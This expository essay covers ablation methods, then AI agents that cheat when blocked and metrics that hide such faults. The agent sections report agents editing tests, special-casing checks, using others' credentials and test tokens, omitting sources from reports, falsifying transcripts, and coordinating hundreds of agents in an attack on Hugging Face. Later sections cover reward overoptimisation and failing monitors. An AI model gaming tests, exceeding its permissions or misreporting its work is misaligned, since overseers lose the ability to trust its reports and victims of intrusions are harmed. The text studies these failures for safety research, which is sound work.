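Researchers can choose what replaces the missing part's output. Setting the output to zero is simple, but it also removes the part's average output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) argues for keeping that average, because removing it does extra damage that makes the part look more important than it is. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the constant that gives the network the lowest expected error. *MIB* (2025) searches for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the average. These methods reduce unnecessary damage, but later parts can still compensate.

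Ahmad and colleagues add that standard ablations remove varying amounts of signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for a true statement and 1 for a matching false one. Setting it to 2 would remove the distinction. Setting it to 0 pushes it past the value for false, to a dose of −2, and this dose differs for every pair of statements.

Researchers can measure a part's direct contribution by removing it while holding the later parts at their normal outputs. Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing the normalisation. Researchers can find duplicates by removing several parts together. In a small network trained to sort, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found that removing certain parts one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1% each on average, while removing them all at once reduced it by 43.8%. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) removes a part twice,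 once from the full network and once from only the parts that researchers think do the job. If the damage is much greater in the second case, the full network probably contains a duplicate that the researchers missed.

Gong and colleagues use self-repair to find backups. They measure how much the output changes when they remove a candidate part from the intact network, and again after they have removed the main parts. Then they rank candidates by how much the change grows. In simplified form, the backup in the table scores 4 − 1 − 0 = 3, since removing it changes the output by nothing at first and by 3 units once the head is gone. On the name task, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When the researchers instead began by removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage,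 the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

Somebody has to identify the main parts before the method can be used. It also works less well on other mechanisms. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

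## What language-model agents do when a task is blocked

When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, any compensation happens inside the model during a single run. Language models that work as agents also face external obstacles, such as a missing file, a failing test or a website that won't load, and they can spend hours or days trying to get past them.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its task and writes a command. A program runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes another command. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. An error message is more text for the model to respond to, so when one attempt fails, the model tends to try a different one.

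### Persistence and permission

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, but the project won't start because it relies on a version of a library that no longer exists. The agent reads the error, installs a compatible version and goes back to the bug. Nearly any programmer would be glad of this, though nobody asked for it. Now suppose the library is in a private repository, and the agent gets in with a colleague's password that it found in an old file. A short summary of either run would describe a broken dependency and a repair, even though the agent had no permission to use the password.

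Rowan Howard-Jones, a researcher who helped investigate a group of agents on Tencent's cloud, gave a similar example to a Bloomberg columnist, whose article Mint republished. Someone who asks an agent to check their bank balance but forgets to provide the login details doesn't want the agent to hack into the bank.

The number of attempts an agent makes is a poor guide to whether it has gone too far. Trying somebody else's password is a violation even if the agent does it only once, whereas fifty attempts to install a library on its own machine are at worst a nuisance.

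Training can make an agent more likely to take shortcuts that its instructions forbid. Suppose an agent gets 1 point if its program passes the tests and nothing otherwise, and its task is impossible to do legitimately. Admitting this earns 0, while a forbidden shortcut that works one time in ten earns 0.1 on average. If a reviewer catches one attempt in fifty and takes away a point, the shortcut still earns 0.08, so reinforcement learning will favour it.

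Designers could give 0.2 points for reporting that a task is impossible, which would make the honest report the better choice here. But unless they checked those reports, an agent would also score higher on average by giving up on any solvable task it had less than a 20% chance of finishing. Some limits, like the strain on the tokamak, are missing from both the instructions and the score.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

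Measuring how often agents cheat is hard because a program that passes its tests may be a real solution or a trick, and someone has to read the code to tell which. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the instructions.

ImpossibleBench adapts tasks from two existing programming collections. LiveCodeBench has short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench has bugs to fix in real software projects with many files. The "one-off" version of each task changes the expected answer in one test. In one problem, for example, a function must count certain integers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the same function call might have to return both 4 and 5.

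Agents had instructions to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. An agent could pass only by violating these instructions, so one that obeyed them would score 0%.

A language model wrote the altered tests, so the researchers checked the SWE-bench ones by running them with each project's real fix and then with no fix. They discarded any test that passed in either case, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting tests. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tests this way because those problems have no standard solutions.

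OpenAI's GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required, or that counted calls to a function so that it could return a different result the second time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider mix of methods.

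A pass proves that the code breaks the written description, but the model may not have noticed the contradiction, which would be easier to miss in a large project than in a short problem. The rate also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, so a model that is better at programming could score higher because its cheats work more often, even if it doesn't try more of them.

### What raises and lowers the rate

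Zhong and colleagues tried several wordings of the instructions, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. Removing the demand to pass all the tests helped little. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either wording. The strictest version, which told agents to stop and explain any contradiction, reduced the cheating rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

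The same change had a much smaller effect on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Letting the models hand the task to a person worked better there, at least for OpenAI's models.

| Change | Tasks (conflicting version) | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
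| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to call a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to call a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions had already told agents to stop, but a formal way of stopping still helped a lot, perhaps because flagging the task ended the run immediately. In the main experiments, which lacked this option, agents had to complete a fixed number of turns and received feedback after each failed submission. An agent that stopped and explained the problem would have faced another turn and another report of failed tests. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so an easy exit is not enough for every model.

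Allowing several submissions gave agents more chances to finish ordinary SWE-bench tasks, but also more chances to cheat on the conflicting ones. Averaged over all the models, it raised the success rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access was especially effective with Claude Opus 4.1 because it prevented edits to the tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

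### Newer models

*ImpossibleBench* tested models from 2025, and the evidence on newer models is less controlled. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys this evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks. The reviewing model judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out in 63% of the successful runs. Programmers often look up existing fixes, and doing so counts as cheating here only because the benchmark is meant to measure problem-solving. Unlike a pass on *ImpossibleBench*, the 63% figure also depends on the reviewing model's judgement.

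METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in the same month that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR therefore did not treat the results as a robust measure of the model's abilities. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. It documented 18 attempts to recover the answers, two of which succeeded, but this count does not show how often the model makes such attempts.

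These cases all come from tests, where cheating can raise a score. Transluce, a research group, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, Transluce found both behaviours often and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.

Rogero argues that agents often escalate when they can no longer use an easy cheat. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get the same result with other commands. Kunvar Thaman's benchmark found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Both results fit the idea that the obstacle itself prompts the cheating. Training may strengthen the tendency. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 increasingly favoured the grading program over people's instructions during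 training.

Studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found that they generally do, except for Anthropic's Claude family, whose newer models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench*, a benchmark of long coding tasks, found less cheating overall among more capable models. The studies use different tasks and measures, so their results may not conflict.

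### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Agents were told to use only that weakness and that any other approach would fail.

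But not every weakness gives an attacker a way in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit as intended. Many of OpenAI's agents therefore had impossible tasks, like those in *ImpossibleBench*, though here the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents came to work together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of those with impossible tasks started looking for other ways to get a passing score. Some noticed traces of one another in an internal service that they all used, and on 8 July one agent left a message there asking for ideas. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

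OpenAI had already closed an earlier version of this channel. On 4 July, agents overloaded the same service and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the next day the agents in them were communicating again.

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check how agents obtained them. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would check this. Hundreds of them then spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected.

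According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. They broke into the company's servers and gained access to private data, but they never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. On 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down, so METR could not tell whether they would eventually have succeeded.

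#### How much the score explains

In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent that cheats improves its own result. But on the message board, some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the outcome. Some had little to lose, because they assumed in their reasoning that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. Even so, pursuing their own scores does not fully explain this behaviour. In their reasoning, the agents often mentioned helping "peers" or the "collective". One researcher told METR that the agents' training had in certain cases included collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. METR did not investigate this.

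Ignorance of the rules is also a poor explanation. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). One refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

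METR also had a language model label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 agents expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping peers. METR did not check these labels in detail, and an agent's written reasoning is only partial evidence of what caused its behaviour.

OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. It also attributes the actions to attempts to complete the evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These descriptions are compatible because the agents were trying to pass the evaluations without doing what the evaluations were for. Since these runs were evaluations, a tendency to pursue the score by any means would have to come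 from earlier training or from the situation itself.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach. Rogero claims that OpenAI reinforced it by continuing to train models while they were exploiting internal systems. That would fit the reward example, in which a forbidden shortcut increases expected reward as long as it works often enough and reviewers rarely catch it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Rogero's claim.

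#### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model, and the rest ran an internal research model. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR cannot rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

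In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own record. METR found only small tests of falsification, but more skilful changes would have been harder to detect. Most transcripts were also missing some activity.

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, agreed the questions with METR, and could redact non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in its analysis. The investigation also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, though there are signs that it was. The Decoder reports that the models also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) describes outside researchers' evidence that OpenAI agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki by June. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround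 for the others that involved a backup page.

### The borrowed test tokens

An earlier case involved a single agent, rather than the hundreds in the Hugging Face attack. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was working on a training task that involved updating a cryptocurrency-trading prototype. It had to deploy some code on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum. This requires test tokens, which have no monetary value and which websites normally give away, but the model could not get any.

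Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* recounts what happened next, based on OpenAI's report. The model searched for accounts whose access details were publicly known, found one with enough tokens and used them to finish the deployment. Along the way, its written reasoning considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the tokens were worthless and in effect abandoned, and that using them was fine. The model's final report did not mention where the tokens came from.

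The agent's reasoning about harm may have been right, since little or nothing of value changed hands, but low harm did not give it permission to act. OpenAI drew the same distinction and concluded that a model can replace an account holder's consent with its own judgement of the likely damage. This reasoning would be much more dangerous where the agent could misjudge the value.

The agent may have left the tokens out of its final report to hide their source, or because the task was to deploy some code and summaries leave out many steps. Either way, someone who read only that report would have seen a successful deployment. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September. A single case cannot show how often OpenAI's models do this. The incident happened in training, so a reward for finishing the task could have made the behaviour more likely, but Tom's Guide does not explain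 how OpenAI scored the run.

### Which entrance to the zoo?

In the autumn of 2026, agents on Tencent's cloud service were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The answer was on Amap, Alibaba's map service, but Amap blocked their automated requests. They tried other ways to reach it, as did agents with similar questions about parks, museums and hospitals.

Swarmchasers, a group of researchers, detected this from outside. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that they recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* puts the number at more than 2,600. Most of the attempts failed. In a sample of 2,372 that ended on 4 October, nearly half led to an empty map page or a login prompt, and almost a quarter to a blank tab. Swarmchasers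 found no evidence that the agents had got through Amap's main defences.

The total doesn't measure how persistent any one agent was, because a few agents that each tried hundreds of times would produce the same count as hundreds of agents that each gave up after a few tries.

Tencent confirmed that the agents came from its evaluations of other companies' models, and said that some had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior". Its review found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, whereas METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* explains that Swarmchasers could not identify the models. Swarmchasers also could not tell whether an agent had read a result or completed its task.

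The agents' behaviour in the last days may partly reflect the researchers' own intervention. After publishing an initial account on 4 October, the researchers planted invisible text on a web page, some of it false, inviting the agents to contact them. Agents began sending messages on 7 October. When the researchers and a reporter asked some of the agents about their motives, the agents said they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. That is plausible, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation whatever caused its behaviour, so the pattern of blocked requests followed by new methods is better evidence.

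Several agents got information from saved copies of public pages, which a person might also have tried. But another method got real data by using an access key that another company had accidentally exposed. The researchers could not tell whose account paid for those requests. If agents got credit only for an answer, one that reported the block and stopped would have scored no better than one that never tried.

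## Why the designer's metric moves late or not at all

OpenAI's agent used someone else's test tokens, but a count of successful deployments would never have revealed this because the deployment worked. A metric can also miss a strategy that changes the results. The strategy may be too rare to affect an average, or training may push the metric up while the outcome people want gets worse. The metric may also count only complete successes, or measure a different part of the system from the one users depend on.

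### Rare behaviour in a large average

Suppose a team tests an agent on 1,000 episodes, or separate attempts at a task, and it passes 60% of them. If the episodes are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the pass rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. Now suppose the agent starts to use a forbidden shortcut in 0.5% of episodes. Even if it would otherwise have failed all of these, the pass rate rises by only half a point, a third of the standard error. If it would have passed them anyway, the rate doesn't change at all.

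If the team knows the old pass rate exactly, it needs 0.24 / 0.0025² = 38,400 episodes for half a point to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a change as real. If it has to estimate the old rate too, it needs 76,800 episodes from before the change and as many from after it. Even then, a true half-point shift would measure below the threshold about half the time by chance.

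Someone who could recognise the shortcut in any episode would need far fewer episodes to detect it. If the shortcut appears in 0.5% of episodes, the chance of seeing no instance in $n$ episodes is $0.995^n$, which drops below 5% at 598 episodes. Real detectors make mistakes, but one that wrongly flagged 1% of normal episodes would flag about six of them in those 598, along with three real cases on average, and a person could read all nine transcripts in an afternoon.

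Averages can hide faults in training too. When engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another calculates the updates. Both run the same model, but small numerical differences can make them assign different probabilities to the same token. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a severe mismatch at a few tokens, or even one, often causes training to collapse. Such a token may have a probability above 0.4 in the first program and 0.01 in the second, while the average difference for the other tokens is about 0.001. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one difference of 0.39 raises the average only from 0.001 to 0.0014. The team therefore applies a threshold to each token's difference.

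### When training pushes on the metric

A larger sample doesn't help if the metric is wrong. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, and optimisation favours the answers it overrates.

Measuring the damage directly would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

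They measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward then followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

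With reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory.

The true reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so the reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

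Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.25 and the proxy score equals $d$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which we can use to estimate how many answers are needed to reach each distance.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing from six, although the proxy score is three times as high. A team that watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

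Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

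Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward were also normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true reward on average. If the noise and the true reward varied equally, half of any gain in the proxy would be real.

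Checking the proxy at the start of training gives little protection. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but that the correlation breaks down when the policy reaches unfamiliar outputs.

The experiment used one type of task and a gold model with the same basic design as the proxies, so real preferences may produce different curves. It also left out errors in human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

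Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a team optimise. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons in the data, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, and it may exploit the proxy's errors.

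They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The peak true reward rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only 40% as $M$ grows 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

### Sudden falls in the true reward

Gao and colleagues' curves bend gradually, so occasional checks against the true reward could catch the decline. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found declines that would be much harder to anticipate. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them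 on a separate true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the score dropped abruptly at a certain network size.

In one traffic task, a network controls a few cars that have to join a busy motorway. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks merge the cars, which slows the traffic a little, while larger ones stop the cars on the slip road and never let them merge.

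Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it keeps waiting, the other 20 travel at 25 and the average across all 21 is 23.8. The proxy, average speed, is then 19% higher, but the waiting driver never finishes the journey. The drop in the designer's metric is probably abrupt because the car has few options between merging and stopping.

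These drops appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they show that tests on small networks can be a poor guide to larger ones, but not that the true reward will collapse suddenly during a single training run. In a separate experiment on Riverraid, Pan and colleagues varied the length of training and found that the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward declined. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even when training on the proxy did harm.

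Some of the "true" rewards are debatable. In the insulin task, the proxy measures the patient's health risk and the true reward measures the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and many patients would call that an improvement. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it included the political damage from acting before the public could see the danger.

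Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could find bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave the detectors a small trusted policy that people had checked, and 74 others to classify as acceptable or problematic. The detectors measured how differently each policy would act from the trusted one in the same situations. A detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task. Someone facing a new kind of fault would therefore not know which detector to trust. The detectors could also flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better.

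*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for reward hacking in a language model's internal activity instead of its actions. Its detector learns from one normal model and one fine-tuned only on examples of reward hacking. The study then applies the detector to models for which such examples made up 5% to 90% of the fine-tuning data.

### Organisms that stopped during the test

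A separate test can fail in the same way as a training reward if its results determine which candidates survive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster.

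Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself there. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, while inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. They didn't need to know they were being tested, because a mutation that happened to halt copying on those inputs protected its carriers from deletion and so spread.

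Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and its surviving descendants could still benefit from the tasks afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main environment and deleting any organism about to outpace its ancestors. He was now measuring the behaviour he cared about, so the organisms could no longer behave differently when measured.

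In another case from the collection, the search damaged the metric. A program-repair system compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which it kept in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the evaluation then gave perfect scores to that candidate and others that were still broken.

### Progress that accuracy cannot show

In the next examples, the metric responds only when a system has nearly finished learning something, even though nobody has tampered with it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that learn parities. The network sees a string of zeros and ones, and the right answer depends on whether a few particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The network is not told which positions matter.

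Suppose the correct answer depends on whether the values at three input positions add up to an odd or even total. A network that has found only two of the positions still has 50% accuracy, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Accuracy jumps only once the network can use all three. Barak and colleagues showed that ordinary training was gradually strengthening the connections to the relevant positions while the accuracy and the loss hardly moved, so the network had not found them by a lucky random search.

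Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a similar case in more detail in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers on a dial with 113 positions, so that 112 plus 2 is 1. The network soon memorised its training examples but did badly on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, a pattern researchers call grokking.

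The finished network represented numbers as rotations round a circle, using a handful of frequencies. The researchers returned to earlier versions of the network and removed everything except those frequencies from its calculations. Performance with this restriction began to improve well before it did on the ordinary test. The network had been learning the general method while its memorised answers still interfered, and ordinary test performance rose sharply as training removed those answers.

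This measure would have given an early warning only to somebody who already knew how the finished network worked, so it cannot be used as a general warning of methods nobody has seen before.

### Does the metric create the jump?

The same issue underlies a dispute about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as language models grow. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the choice of metric often causes the abruptness.

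Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If a test counts only fully correct answers, the model's expected score is $p^5$.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average correct digits | Chance of a complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

A metric that gives partial credit counts the first stage as half the work, but a test of complete answers shows almost no progress until the second. Schaeffer and colleagues found that giving models partial credit for arithmetic turned many of the apparent jumps in performance into smooth improvements. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing harsh metrics.

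Those who believe abilities appear abruptly reply that the harsh metric is often the useful one, since a bank, for example, can't accept a payment with four correct digits out of five. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a separate objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by their loss in predicting ordinary text and found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until this loss fell below a threshold, even with a continuous metric.

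Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the published jumps, but their argument does not show that every ability develops smoothly. Both kinds of metric are useful for spotting new strategies. Partial credit can give earlier warning that an agent is learning the steps of an attack. A test of the complete attack shows when it starts to work, which can still happen suddenly if every step has to succeed.

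### Training faults that reward did not show

Metrics can hide deterioration as well as progress. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained simulated attackers to break into computer networks and recorded what happened inside their policies. In the largest network, with 500 machines, they used a reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation. One of their measures was entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its choices over many actions and near zero when it almost always picks the same one. Entropy is 2.7 with 15 equally likely actions, but about 0.08 if one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest.

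For the first 18 training episodes, entropy was high and reward generally improved. Between episodes 19 and 25, entropy collapsed almost to zero while reward was still rising. Performance got worse only afterwards and did not recover. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the policy's most likely action was always to connect to Git, a code-storage service.

Reward therefore revealed the problem later than entropy did. But low entropy is not in itself a problem, because a policy that has found the right action should choose it confidently. Goel and colleagues describe the order of events as causal, though they did not artificially keep entropy high to test whether that would preserve performance. The experiment was also entirely in simulation.

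In a separate test, they trained attackers by a different method and made them replay surprising experiences more often. This replay made the attackers less successful in the two largest networks. Reward did show this drop, but not the reason for it. The record of prediction errors suggested that training kept returning to surprising experiences that were no longer informative.

Engineers who train language models now watch similar signals. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims that most failed runs give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. One sign is a steady fall in entropy from about 0.4 to below 0.05. Another is a loss of variation in reward. A common training method generates a group of answers to each question and credits each answer by

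$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If every answer earns the same reward, none stands out and the model learns nothing from the group, however high the average is.

No single signal detects every failure. *RAGEN-2* (2026) found that some runs kept producing almost perfectly formatted answers although they had collapsed by the study's own measure. It also found that entropy was only very weakly correlated with variation in reward (−0.14), so healthy entropy doesn't rule out a loss of useful reward.

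The mismatch between the generating and training programs is another candidate for an early warning. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared training with and without it, and identified it as a significant trigger of collapse on its own. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, argue that it adds an unintended term to the objective:

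$$J'(\theta) = J(\theta) + \Delta J(\theta)$$

Here $J$ is the objective the engineers wrote and $\Delta J$ is the distortion. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the mismatch grew during training, even though both programs received the same weights at every step. When the researchers corrected for the distortion without removing the mismatch, the mismatch grew more slowly and the model scored better on validation problems. This supports their explanation, but the mismatch still grew, so other causes probably contribute. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch surged at about the same time as validation accuracy collapsed, near step 300, so an alarm on the mismatch would have given little or no warning in that case.

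### Gray failure

A metric can also accurately measure the wrong part of a system. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in cloud computing, drawing on experience with Microsoft's Azure service. A monitor may report a component as healthy while the applications that depend on it are failing. The paper calls this difference in what the two can detect "differential observability".

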